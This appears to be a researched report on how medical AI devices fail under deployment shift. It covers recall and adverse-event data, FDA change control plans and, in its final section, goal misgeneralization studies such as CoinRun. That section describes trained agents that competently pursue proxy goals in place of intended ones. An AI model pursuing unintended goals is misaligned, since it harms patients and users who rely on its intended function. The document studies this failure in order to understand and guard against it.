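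Ren and colleagues also found a link between recalls and usage problems, in which people did not use a device as its manufacturer expected. They drew on FDA reports and on safety notices from 18 European countries. Companies had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with a reported usage problem, compared with 31 of the other 872. After adjustment, devices with usage problems had 3.33 times the recall risk at any given time, with a credible interval from 0.97 to 10.71.

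This finding is the closest to deployment shift, since Ren and colleagues suggest that usage problems may arise when people use a device in settings unlike the original ones. But the category would also include a patient's use of an expired test strip. Manufacturers issue the notices to announce corrections, so a notice and a recall may describe the same event. The estimates are also very uncertain. For a device with no clinical study and a usage problem in the European notices, the model's estimated chance of recall within a year is 48.8%, with an interval from 9.8% to 98.3%.

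### What the recorded causes leave out

Lin and colleagues give an example of a stated recall reason for each of their 40 devices, and most are ordinary faults, such as lubricating grease that left marks on head scans, a probe handle that could crack, and software that flipped images or brought up the wrong patient. Testing a model's accuracy in new conditions would not have revealed the problem with the handle. One device had "low sensitivity", which delayed diagnosis and treatment. A shift could have caused this, but the model could also have been weak from the start.

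*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) tallied the official root causes of 162 recalls. Software design accounted for 68 (42%), and another 37 (23%) were still under investigation by the company. None fell under "software in the use environment", the category that sounds most like a deployment shift.

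That zero is weak evidence that shifts are rare. The list has no category for a change in the patients or the data, and the manufacturer mainly does the analysis of the cause. If a model failed on images from a new scanner, the company could reasonably blame the software design, since a better design might have handled those images. Lee and colleagues sorted causes by their effects instead and classed 109 of the 182 events as diagnostic or measurement errors. But either a flipped image or a new patient population can cause a diagnostic error, so that count doesn't show how many events involved a shift.

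### Adverse-event reports and their gaps

The FDA collects adverse-event reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 943 of its reports about AI-enabled devices from 2010 to 2023. Every report lacked the location of the event, 32% lacked the date, and 73% did not show whether the person reporting was a health professional. Location is also missing from about 90% of reports on medical devices in general, but the gap does more harm for AI-enabled devices because without a location nobody can check whether failures cluster at hospitals with a new scanner or an unusual mix of patients.

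The reports also come from very few products. Babic and colleagues state that more than 98% came from fewer than five devices. This is hard to reconcile with their own breakdown by product type, in which the four largest types account for 776 reports, or 82%. On either figure, the database contains little information about most AI devices. Two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a home glucose monitor, account for 594 of the reports. Their makers may be more diligent about reporting, so these products are not necessarily worse than the others.

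Even a detailed report may not establish the cause. In one case, an analysis of a heart scan missed disease in a patient who later needed urgent care. The company traced the miss to an analyst's mistake, not the software. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes 16 reports that Medtronic heart monitors failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed the reports and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm.

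Reuters also counted at least 1,401 reports on AI-enabled devices between 2021 and October 2025, of which at least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The share of failures caused by software could differ from this 8%, because a nurse who sees a wrong result usually can't tell whether it came from the model, the sensor or the patient's unusual condition. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns that the reports alone cannot establish how common an event is or what caused it, partly because many events go unreported and the database lacks information on how often people use each device.

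### Why a slow loss of accuracy may never appear

A manufacturer must report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it recurred. This rule suits failures such as a pump stopping, but it suits covariate and concept shift badly because they often change a model's error rate without producing any single event that looks like a malfunction.

Suppose a model detects 90% of cancers at a hospital that sees 100 cases a year, and only 80% after a change of scanner. Missed cancers rise from 10 a year to 20, but each additional miss looks just like the expected ones. Counting misses would reveal the change only slowly. With 25 cases a quarter, the expected number of misses rises from 2.5 to 5, yet even the unchanged model would miss five or more in about one quarter out of ten. And if a radiologist catches the cancers that the model misses, no patient is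 harmed and there may be nothing to report.

Babic and colleagues make the same point about risk scores. If a device estimates that a patient has an 80% chance of disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still be right, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is clearly wrong, but only someone looking at the whole group can see it. Similarly, the jump in Mia's recall rate in Aberdeen was visible in monthly totals but not in any one woman's result. Babic and colleagues add that doctors who find a tool unhelpful may just ignore it, so nobody files a report.

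The codes for describing device failures now include some specific to AI. In a worked example from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum's coding guide (IMDRF, 2026), software misses pneumonia in a 73-year-old with chronic lung disease, who then needs intensive care. The investigation finds too few elderly patients with other illnesses in the training data, and the guide assigns a code for a problem with AI training or validation. This is an improvement, but the code does not show whether the developers had declared that the model would work for such patients. The problem also appeared only after a software update, so the same code covers both a gap in the data and a change to the product. The process began with a seriously ill patient, and a slow decline in performance may never produce such a case.

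In March 2026, the FDA launched a new reporting platform that it planned to extend to medical devices by the end of May, replacing MAUDE. It promised faster publication and easier searching but announced no change in what companies must report. In October 2026, *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) still described the FDA's database as unable to capture gradual degradation.

### What can be inferred

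Early recalls could result from gaps between testing and use, such as an unfamiliar scanner at the first hospital to use a model. They could also result from software faults, such as crashes on the hospital's network, and the recorded reasons for recalls include many faults of that sort. The timing of recalls can't distinguish between these explanations because the studies don't show which one produces early recalls more often.

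The share of failures due to undeclared shifts cannot be calculated from these records, because nobody knows what fraction of each kind of failure is reported. Better cause codes alone would not fix this. Suppose undeclared shifts caused 50 of 100 failures. If 10% of those failures and 60% of the others were reported, the database would contain 5 shift failures and 30 others, and the share would appear to be 14% instead of 50%. Actual reports probably also understate the share, because people notice a crash more easily than a loss of accuracy.

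It is also usually impossible to tell whether a shift was declared, because there is often no list to check the failure against. Of the 691 devices that Lin and colleagues studied, only 127 had a public summary that gave the number of test sites, and only 31 had one that described the patients' demographics.

### What a useful record would contain

A useful record would start with each device's declaration and the conditions in which the developers tested the device. Both would need dates, because nobody could apply the hindsight test without them.

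Each hospital would then regularly report how many patients the device assessed, how many cases it refused, which version was running, and what equipment and software supplied its data. In Aberdeen, the software version explained Mia's extra recalls. The record would also need the model's accuracy against confirmed diagnoses, broken down by site and patient group. It should include places where conditions changed and the model still performed well, because failures alone cannot show how often a shift does harm.

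After a failure, the company could rerun the deployed version on the original test data. If it also did badly there, the cause would more likely be a software fault than a shift. A shift would be more likely if it still did well on the old cases but poorly on a similar number of new ones.

Babic and colleagues propose part of this, a quarterly report from manufacturers on substantial changes to the training data or the conditions of use. Parts of the report could be automated. The AEGIS system logs each model update with its accuracy, a score for how far the incoming data have shifted, and a separate alarm for the version already in use. In a test on sepsis data, with batches of 500 patients, the score flagged every batch from a second hospital and none from the first. But the score measures only covariate shift. To detect concept shift, a hospital also has to know which patients turned out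 to have the disease, and in cancer screening that can take years.

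## FDA plans for changes named in advance

When a device loses accuracy in new conditions, its manufacturer may need to retrain the model. Manufacturers generally need a new FDA submission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, and retraining can count as one. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the manufacturer get permission in advance. The manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make and explains how it will test each one, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If the FDA authorizes both, the manufacturer can later make the listed changes without a new submission.

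A PCCP resembles a declared list of shifts because both name changes and set limits on them. But a PCCP lists changes to the device, whereas a deployment shift is a change in the patients, equipment or hospital around the device.

### From a 2019 proposal to law

The FDA proposed these plans in April 2019 so that manufacturers could keep improving their models with new data. The agency allowed some plans before any law mentioned them, according to Al-Faruque (2026), in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which governs medical devices. Under this section, a change that is consistent with an authorized plan does not need a new submission. The device must remain safe and effective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The FDA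 may also require a plan to include performance requirements, labeling, and notification if the device does not work as intended.

Section 515C is not limited to AI, and FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024) is a draft policy for devices in general. For AI, the agency issued a draft in April 2023 and the final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), on December 4, 2024.

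The agency reissued the AI guidance on August 18, 2025, and seems to have kept the structure of the policy, although smaller changes are possible. The web page for the new version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), describes the same three-part plan and lists no changes. Yoo (2025), in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, lists none either. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, mention a decision flowchart and example scenarios, but both were already in the December version.

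FDA guidance is advice, so a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law. But once the FDA has authorized a plan, the manufacturer has to follow it when making changes under it.

### The three parts of a plan

The Description of Modifications lists each planned change and the performance the device should have afterward. The FDA recommends listing only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. For example, the manufacturer might retrain the model on new data from the same kinds of patients, let the device accept images from another make or version of scanner, or adapt the device to a particular group within the population it already serves. The description should also state how often updates will come, whether they will be automatic, and whether every hospital will get the same version. By law, every listed change must keep the device within its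 intended use.

The Modification Protocol describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update for each change. A manufacturer can specify what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a drift in the data over time. The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the most recent version. Comparison with the original guards against a slow decline. If each update were tested only against the previous version and allowed to detect up to 2 percentage points fewer cancers, the device could lose 10 points over five updates without failing a test. If an update does fail and the manufacturer cannot resolve the problem, the protocol should commit the manufacturer to recording the failure and not releasing the update.

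The Impact Assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination. Two changes that are safe separately may not be safe together. For example, a manufacturer might lower a mammography model's threshold to find more cancers and also add a scanner whose images produce slightly higher scores. Each change alone might raise the recall rate by an acceptable amount, but together they might raise it too far.

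An authorized plan therefore has the same parts as a declaration. It only permits the manufacturer to release a change after it has passed its test. Unlike a worst-case guarantee, the plan gives no assurance about conditions that nobody tested.

### When a change falls outside the plan

Before releasing a change, the manufacturer checks whether the plan lists it and whether its work followed the protocol. If both are true, the manufacturer documents the change and releases it. If the plan does not list the change, the ordinary rules apply, and they may require a new submission.

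If a manufacturer makes a change listed in its predetermined change control plan (PCCP) but does not follow the protocol, it will probably need a new submission, because a PCCP is meant to contain only changes that would otherwise have needed one. In October 2025, an FDA official again advised manufacturers to include only such changes and urged them to describe each one in detail (Al-Faruque, 2025, *PCCPs*).

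The FDA counts it as a deviation if a manufacturer does not or cannot follow its plan. Selling a device after a deviation is generally illegal, and the agency can seize the product or seek an injunction. A manufacturer may still skip a listed change or submit it for ordinary review instead. Revising the plan generally requires another submission.

### Changes to the device and changes in the world

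A PCCP governs the changes a manufacturer makes to its device. Mia had no PCCP, but if it had, the scanner upgrade in Aberdeen would not have violated the plan. The upgrade roughly tripled Mia's recall rate, so Mia's manufacturer, Kheiron, could have complied fully while Mia recalled far too many women.

The table separates the two kinds of change.

| Situation | Conditions of use | Device | What a PCCP does |
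|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital upgrades its scanner software and nobody adjusts the model | Changed | Unchanged | Nothing, until the manufacturer decides on a repair |
| The manufacturer retrains the model to reduce false alarms among the same kinds of patients | Unchanged | Changed | Permits the update if the plan lists it and it passes its tests |
| The manufacturer makes the device compatible with a new camera | Changed | Changed | Permits the new camera if it meets the listed specifications and the device passes its tests |
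| The manufacturer retrains the model because the patients have changed | Changed | Changed | Permits the retraining if the plan lists it and the new model passes its tests |

A PCCP helps with a deployment shift when one of its listed changes adapts the device to the new conditions. Adding a camera is the simplest case. The manufacturer names the new source of images, sets minimum specifications and tests the device with it, and so also declares the shift by listing the change in the plan.

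A manufacturer can list retraining in its plan without naming the shift that will make it necessary. The FDA asks how the manufacturer will keep its data relevant as equipment, clinical practice, patient populations and diseases change. It also recommends test data from several sites that did not supply the training data. These measures make tests more likely to reflect current conditions, but neither specifies how large a shift the device must withstand.

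### Listed smartphones and an unlisted camera

In one hypothetical example from the guidance, software analyzes photographs of skin lesions to help a primary care provider make a diagnosis. The manufacturer validated it with one camera. Its PCCP lists an extension to other computing platforms, including smartphones and tablets, that have a two-dimensional camera meeting minimum specifications. The software must also reach a minimum level of performance on the new platform.

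The manufacturer finds two smartphones that meet the specifications. In tests, the software performs as well with them as it did originally, within the statistical limits that the protocol sets. The manufacturer can therefore update the labeling, inform users and release the new version without another submission.

The manufacturer then wants to use a thermographic camera, which records heat. The plan does not list this technology, so the manufacturer needs a new submission. It also needs one for a version that patients would use themselves. The images might be much the same, but a patient could misread a result that a health professional would question, and the plan does not cover the risks of patient use. The conditions the FDA has reviewed therefore also include who uses the device.

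A listed smartphone could still cause problems if its maker released an update that sharpened every photograph. The phone would remain on the list and the skin software would be unchanged, so the software's manufacturer would have no modification to submit, but its test results might no longer apply. This would repeat the problem in Aberdeen. A more careful plan could list each phone's software version as well as its model and require a new test for each version. The manufacturer would still have to find out about an update before testing it.

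### A planned retraining that fails the plan

Another example is software that recommends ventilator settings, which a health professional then enters into the machine. When the FDA authorized the software, the manufacturer had too little data on patients with a particular condition. The PCCP allows the manufacturer to retrain the model for these patients and adapt it to individual sites. The manufacturer can release the new model at the relevant sites if it follows the protocol and the model meets the criteria for patient outcomes and adverse events.

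In another version of the example, the manufacturer retrains the model but has to use a different reference standard, which is the method for deciding the correct answer for each patient. The manufacturer then needs a new submission, even though the plan lists the retraining.

This restriction applies even when the new model could be an improvement, because the acceptance criteria lose their meaning if the definition of a correct answer changes. The Epic sepsis model looked much worse at Michigan partly because the evaluation there used a different definition of sepsis. A manufacturer that could change the definition after seeing its results could choose one that made its model look better.

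A deployment shift can make a plan unusable. Suppose doctors adopt a new definition of a disease. This is a concept shift, and the model needs retraining to match. But if the protocol specifies the old definition, the manufacturer cannot retrain the model under the plan, which would have been the fast route. A manufacturer could reduce this risk by stating in the protocol how it will handle a revised definition, if the FDA agrees.

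The guidance's six examples include eight changes that need a new submission. In seven of these changes, the manufacturer wants to add or claim something new, such as finding collapsed lungs with software designed to check feeding tubes. Only in the ventilator case does the manufacturer have no choice, and the FDA does not give the reason. No example begins with a device that has become less accurate because conditions changed. The FDA seems to have been thinking more about planned improvements than repairs, although the same rules apply to both.

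### Previously unknown risks and rollbacks

The FDA raises unforeseen problems mainly in an appendix of questions for manufacturers to consider. Several concern what happens after an update:

- How, and how often, will the manufacturer monitor for new or previously unknown risks and biases?
- How will it detect changes in performance among particular groups of patients?
- What will it do if it discovers an unknown risk or an unrecognized high-risk group?
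- How will it respond to an unexpected loss of performance?
- How will it track diagnostic errors that do not qualify as adverse events?
- Will it have a plan for rolling back an update, "if applicable"?

The question about diagnostic errors matters because the FDA's adverse-event reports are poorly suited to detecting a gradual rise in ordinary mistakes.

The questions require very little by themselves. The FDA presents them as examples and notes that some will not apply to every submission. A manufacturer with no plan to monitor real-world performance can explain why it does not need one. None of the questions sets a minimum monitoring frequency, a maximum loss of accuracy or a deadline for a response. An answer is probably more binding once the manufacturer has written it into the protocol and the FDA has authorized the plan, since ignoring it would then deviate from the authorized plan.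 The protection therefore depends on what each manufacturer promises and what the FDA's reviewers insist on.

A rollback restores an earlier version of the software, which works well if the update caused the problem. For example, if the old version missed 10% of cancers and the new one misses 20% of the same cases, going back removes the extra errors. But if errors increased because of a new scanner, the old version will probably make them too, because its training data did not include that scanner either. A rollback could even do harm if the update was meant to adapt the model to the new scanner. A manufacturer should therefore run both versions on recent cases before rolling back.

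### How many devices have plans

In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) examined the public summaries of all 168 machine learning-enabled devices that the FDA authorized in 2024. Only 28 of them (16.7%) had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Plans were more common among devices from American companies (17 of 71, or 24%) than among those from other countries (11 of 97, or 11%). Radiology had the most plans (15), but only 12% of its 125 devices had one.

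This count is early, because the FDA did not finalize its guidance until December 2024 and nearly all of these companies had submitted their plans without it. The count would also leave out any plan not mentioned in a public summary. Almarie and colleagues suggest that many manufacturers were unsure how to put such plans into practice.

### The Fibresolve update

Fibresolve, made by the California company Imvaria, is one of the devices with a plan. It analyzes chest CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorized the first version in 2024. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a second version that the company developed under its PCCP.

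The first version used only the scan. The second combines it with a newer type of model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can forcefully breathe out after a full breath. If this information is missing, the software uses the first version.

The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, whose records came from two American medical centers. Of the 83 patients with the disease, the first version identified 34 and the second 37. Of the 217 without it, the first version was right about 188 and the second about 191. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the plan did not require an improvement. It required the new version to meet the same statistical targets as the original, and the researchers to show that it was not worse by 10 percentage points or more. The difference in sensitivity, the share of diseased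 patients that the software identifies, was +3.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to +9.1, so the update passed easily.

The 10-point limit was fairly loose. The first version detected 41% of cases, so a version that lost 10 points would have missed about a quarter of the patients the first one found. Both versions found only 11.8% of cases among patients whose lung capacity was still good, so the extra information did not help detect the mildest disease.

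Testing both versions on the same patients isolates the effect of the update but provides little evidence about future conditions. The records came from registries and clinical trials that enrolled patients between 2005 and 2018. Results were broadly consistent across scanners from four manufacturers, but the groups were too small for firm conclusions about any one manufacturer.

The developers made the update to use newer machine-learning methods and add clinical information, not to respond to a shift. They did prepare for one change in conditions, since the fallback protects patients at a hospital that does not measure lung capacity. It would not help at a hospital that records the measurement incorrectly, because the software would use the incorrect value. Adding an input can therefore make a device more accurate while exposing it to new kinds of shift.

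### How plans could speed up repairs

The best argument that PCCPs protect against deployment shift is that they can get repairs to patients sooner. Suppose a new scanner makes a cancer-detection model less accurate, and the manufacturer takes two months to collect images, retrain the model and test it. If its PCCP lists this retraining, the manufacturer can release the repair immediately. Otherwise, it may have to wait for FDA review. Almarie and colleagues found that the median 510(k) review in 2024 took 151 days.

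In the previous section's example, the new scanner causes 10 extra missed cancers a year. About four of them would occur during a 151-day wait if the hospital kept using the model as before. The true delay could be shorter, since 151 days is the median for all kinds of 510(k) submission and a small change may be quicker to review. But Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues also give the time that separate submissions take as the main reason for the PCCP system.

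A plan also helps in a crisis because the manufacturer and the FDA have already agreed on the test. The manufacturer does not have to design one under pressure, when it might be tempted to choose an easy one. The FDA also allows plans to include local changes, as long as the plan describes the conditions that justify them. For example, a plan could have listed separate thresholds for different versions of scanner software before anyone knew when an upgrade would come. Separate thresholds were the remedy that helped in Aberdeen.

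However, regulatory review is only part of the delay. Someone first has to notice the problem, and the manufacturer then needs recent cases with confirmed diagnoses. If collecting those takes two years, as it might in cancer screening, avoiding a five-month review cuts the total from 29 months to 24. Those five months would be a much larger share of the delay for a condition like sepsis, where the outcome is usually clear within days.

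### When the repair is not on the list

The main objection is that an unforeseen shift may need a repair the plan does not list. The FDA wants plans to list specific changes, so a manufacturer can't reserve the right to make whatever change turns out to be necessary.

This objection is partly right, but a list of repairs can cover more than a list of shifts, because one repair can fix problems with many different causes. In 2019, the manufacturer of a sepsis model might have planned to retrain it every few months on recent patients without thinking of a pandemic, and that retraining might still have helped when COVID-19 arrived. A plan can therefore cover a shift nobody predicted, as long as one of the listed repairs would work.

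Retraining would not have been enough, though, if the model had needed a new input, such as the result of a COVID-19 test, which nobody could have listed in a plan in 2019. The FDA allows plans to include limited additions of new inputs, but its example is a patient's age, which developers already know how to measure and test.

A plan's tests can also block a good repair. Suppose the original model is right for 90% of patients scanned with the old scanner and 60% of those scanned with the new one, while a repaired model is right for 84% and 85%. At a hospital that has only the new scanner, the repair would raise accuracy by 25 points. But if the protocol tests updates only on images from the old scanner and allows a loss of no more than 5 points, the repaired model fails because it loses 6. A manufacturer can avoid this by adding recent cases to its test data, and the FDA asks how newer data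 will supplement or replace older data. The protocol would also need to specify which conditions count most when a repair improves accuracy under some and reduces it under others.

Other repairs are outside any PCCP because they do not involve the device. To fix the session timeouts in Aberdeen, the computer system that sent the images had to be corrected, and the clinics in Thailand needed another way to examine patients whose photographs were rejected. A model can also be used on patients outside its intended use. In one of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer that wants to update a cancer-imaging system with data from such a population must file a new submission.

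Ordinary review may be worth the delay when a shift is unforeseen. If nobody expected the problem, probably nobody has thought through the risks of the repair either, and an outside reviewer may catch a mistake. In the meantime, a hospital can stop using the device, as Michigan did when it paused its sepsis alerts. A pause can harm patients the device was still helping, so the case for a fast repair is stronger when a hospital has no good substitute.

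### Monitoring after release

The FDA has also begun to ask how to detect problems once devices are in use, whether or not anyone predicted them. On September 30, 2025, it requested public comment on practical ways to measure the real-world performance of AI devices (Malek, *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). Better measurement would make PCCPs more useful, because a manufacturer can't begin a repair listed in its plan until it knows something is wrong.

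On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It contains 26 questions about risk assessment, evaluation before sale, monitoring afterward, the large general-purpose models on which many devices depend, and AI agents (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). One idea is to evaluate a device's competence somewhat as medical authorities evaluate and credential clinicians (RAPS, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). This would combine benchmark tests with confirmation in clinical use, and monitoring after release would be in proportion to the risk (AuntMinnie, *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*).

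Generative devices make it harder to rely on a list. A program that measures skin lesions receives photographs, but one that answers medical questions may receive almost anything a patient or doctor can write. Its developers can't test every kind of request before release. A regulator could accept more uncertainty at that stage in return for close monitoring afterward.

This exchange could help with shifts that nobody named, but monitoring finds a fault after some patients have already encountered it, whereas a test before release can keep a faulty device from reaching them. If a device gives 1,000 answers a day, a shift raises its rate of harmful errors from 1% to 3%, and the problem takes 30 days to find and fix, the shift causes 600 additional harmful errors. Accepting more uncertainty would therefore be easier to justify when errors are mild or reversible, or when a clinician checks each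 answer.

FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is for discussion only and is neither draft nor final guidance. The agency is not proposing any change in how it regulates these devices, and it leaves open whether the paper's approaches would require new legal authority. Comments were due October 19, 2026.

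## What goal misgeneralization adds to the comparison

A system can keep all its skills in new conditions and still fail because it learned a different task from the one its developers intended. Researchers have studied this failure mostly in reinforcement learning, where a training algorithm adjusts a program, called an agent, to collect more reward as it acts in an environment. The algorithm strengthens whatever behavior earned reward rather than giving the agent a goal directly, and different goals can lead to the same rewarded behavior.

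In goal misgeneralization, a trained agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one. A proxy goal is an unintended goal that earned the same reward as the intended one during training. In a new maze, an agent with a proxy goal finds its way efficiently to the wrong place, while an agent that has lost its skill bumps into walls or gets stuck.

### The CoinRun experiment

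CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues used it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) for one of the first experimental demonstrations of the problem. Their agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. A program generated the levels, so an agent could not succeed by memorizing a few of them. (A later repetition, *CoinRun* (2023), used 100,000 levels and 200 million time steps.) In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

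The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so the researchers calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible one. The trained agents missed the coin somewhat less often than calculated, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

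"Go to the wall" would have earned the same reward as "go right", so the researchers made the end wall permeable to tell the two proxy goals apart. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through every time. But the critic, the part of the training system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so it had learned a different proxy from the agent's. Across 950 images, a visible coin made no discernible difference to those estimates.

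Agents were much less likely to ignore the coin when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, and the resulting agent collected coins anywhere in the level. The agent therefore succeeded well outside the range used in training, whereas in the experiments with noisy digits, accuracy fell sharply one step outside that range. A likely reason is that "go right" earns less than "get the coin" once the coin moves, and an agent that has learned to get the coin can do so wherever it lies.

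However, slight variation is not always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner, the agents learned to go there. When it could be anywhere in a region around the corner, they still relied on location until the region was quite large.

In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. The researchers then offered the agent a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training reward was equally consistent with seeking yellow objects and seeking lines. Choosing the gem is a mistake only if the developers wanted the agent to seek lines.

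Langosco and colleagues also defined goal misgeneralization mathematically. Let τ be the path that a system takes in new conditions. Then p_agt(τ) is the average probability of that path across agents that pursue some goal, and p_dev(τ) is its average probability across "devices", which follow fixed rules without optimizing anything. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the reward is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average.

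In a small grid, a path to the goal's old location was millions of times more probable for an agent than for a device. A system that had memorized one route and got stuck when its starting point changed had about a 7% probability of being an agent. The calculation is impractical in large environments, so for CoinRun the researchers inferred the goal from behavior.

### The analogy and its premises

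The CoinRun shift is a covariate shift in the terms used for medical models. The levels changed, but the right action in each level, going to the coin, did not. This suggests an argument that applies to declared shifts in general:

1. Training leaves several rules equally successful.
2. Some conditions in deployment separate these rules, so that some succeed and others fail.
3. Developers cannot list every change that would separate them.
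4. A guarantee over the listed changes therefore does not settle which rule the model learned.

Suppose the developers of a CoinRun agent declare three possible deployment shifts, which are faster enemies, wider gaps and longer levels. They prove that the agent will finish at least 95% of levels under any mixture of these shifts, all with the coin at the right-hand end. An agent that goes right and an agent that goes to the coin can both satisfy this guarantee, with the same worst-case risk of 5%. But if the coin is moved, the agent that goes right may miss it most of the time.

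A guarantee still excludes any rule that does badly under a listed condition, so a developer who had listed "the coin may move" would have excluded "go right". Each added condition can exclude more wrong rules, though the developer can't tell from the list whether any remain. If deployment conditions are always on the list, it makes no practical difference which of the remaining rules the model uses.

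Whether deployment separates the rules is an empirical question. In Nastl and Hardt's comparison of causal and ordinary models, features that could have misled the models apparently stayed useful in the new settings, which is a reason not to assume that it does. Even when a proxy exists, a model may not learn it. Langosco and colleagues expect models to favor proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or provide more frequent feedback, but they don't claim that this always happens.

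The medical cases, in which changes to scanner software and billing definitions affected the results, support the claim that developers can't list every separating change. But developers don't have to foresee each event. In CoinRun, varying the coin's position would have been enough, even if the developers didn't know why it might move.

### Equally good models that differ in new conditions

The premise that several rules can do equally well in training has been the easiest to test, because researchers can train the same model many times. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the original source. Training starts from random numbers, and different starting numbers can produce different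 models. These models should all fail in the same way if new conditions alone cause the failures, but in different ways if the models have learned different rules.

D'Amour and colleagues tested this with a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten versions that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of the last stage of training, then tested them on images from a type of camera not used in training. The versions' AUCs varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. Some of that extra variation could be chance, because the new camera had only 287 images and the standard test had 3,712, but a statistical test that allowed for this still found a difference (p = 0.007). Two versions' risk estimates were almost equally reliable on the four familiar cameras but differed markedly in reliability on the new one.

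The evidence from a skin-condition model is weaker. D'Amour and colleagues again trained ten versions and compared their accuracy across skin types. For one type, which made up about a fifth of the test images, the versions differed more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.03). For another, the apparent differences were consistent with chance. The researchers call these results exploratory.

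Their most detailed medical example is a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. The data came from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Doctors usually order a broad set of blood tests in the morning and may order a smaller set at other times for patients who need closer watching. A model can therefore learn from the patient's blood chemistry, the hospital's routine, or both.

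The researchers trained 15 versions of the model, using three network designs with five random starting points each. On ordinary test data, all scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on a measure that combines how many cases a model finds with how many of its alarms are correct. When the researchers shifted the recorded times of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to kidney injury, performance fell and the gaps between versions widened.

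Two versions with the same design but different starting points changed their risk estimates by very different amounts, and the decisions that flipped in each were mostly for different patients or times. A hospital that had compared the two on ordinary data would have had little reason to prefer either.

These tests used deliberately altered data, so they show that the rules differed but not how often the difference would harm patients. In a preliminary experiment, a kidney model trained without the time of day performed just as well on the original data. Distributionally robust training usually reduces accuracy on ordinary data, but when several rules perform equally well there, a developer may be able to choose a safer one without losing accuracy.

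Retraining a model and checking whether the copies disagree will not always reveal that it learned a proxy goal. In CoinRun, agents trained from different random starting points consistently learned to ignore the coin. The training data allowed at least two goals, but the training method favored the same one each time, so agreement between the copies was not a sign of safety.

### Where the analogy fits

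A chest X-ray model that recognizes the hospital from the image closely resembles the CoinRun agent. It still recognizes hospitals well, and it scores images by a consistent rule that worked in training. At a hospital where that rule no longer predicts pneumonia, recognizing the hospital is useless for diagnosing it.

In CoinRun the wrong rule only tied with the right one, but when hospitals have different rates of pneumonia, a model that uses the hospital's identity does better on the pooled data than one that uses only the lungs. D'Amour and colleagues treat this as a separate, structural problem. Their example is a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks contained real information about the doctors' judgment, so the most accurate model for the training data had to use them. A developer who removes such a shortcut should expect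 to lose some accuracy on the original data.

The analogy with goal misgeneralization fits blurred images poorly. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, which on average classified 75.9% of ordinary photographs correctly but only 10.0% under the strongest motion blur. The models became much less accurate rather than switching to another task that they performed well. A larger model with broader pretraining kept more of its accuracy, falling from 86.2% to 51.5%.

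Langosco and colleagues concede that skill and goal are hard to separate outside reinforcement learning. The digit classifiers that relied on small local details, for example, could be described as having either a fragile skill or a wrong rule. One practical check is whether a simple alternative rule predicts the mistakes. If an X-ray model's scores follow the hospital more closely than the disease, the model has probably learned a proxy. Errors with no such pattern suggest lost skill, although the pattern may be hard to find.

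An agent acting on its goal also changes its surroundings, and therefore the situations it meets next, which a classifier seldom does directly. An X-ray model with a wrong rule, for example, gives a wrong score but doesn't change the patient's lungs. Langosco and colleagues point out that a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad situations, whereas an incapable agent mainly causes accidents.

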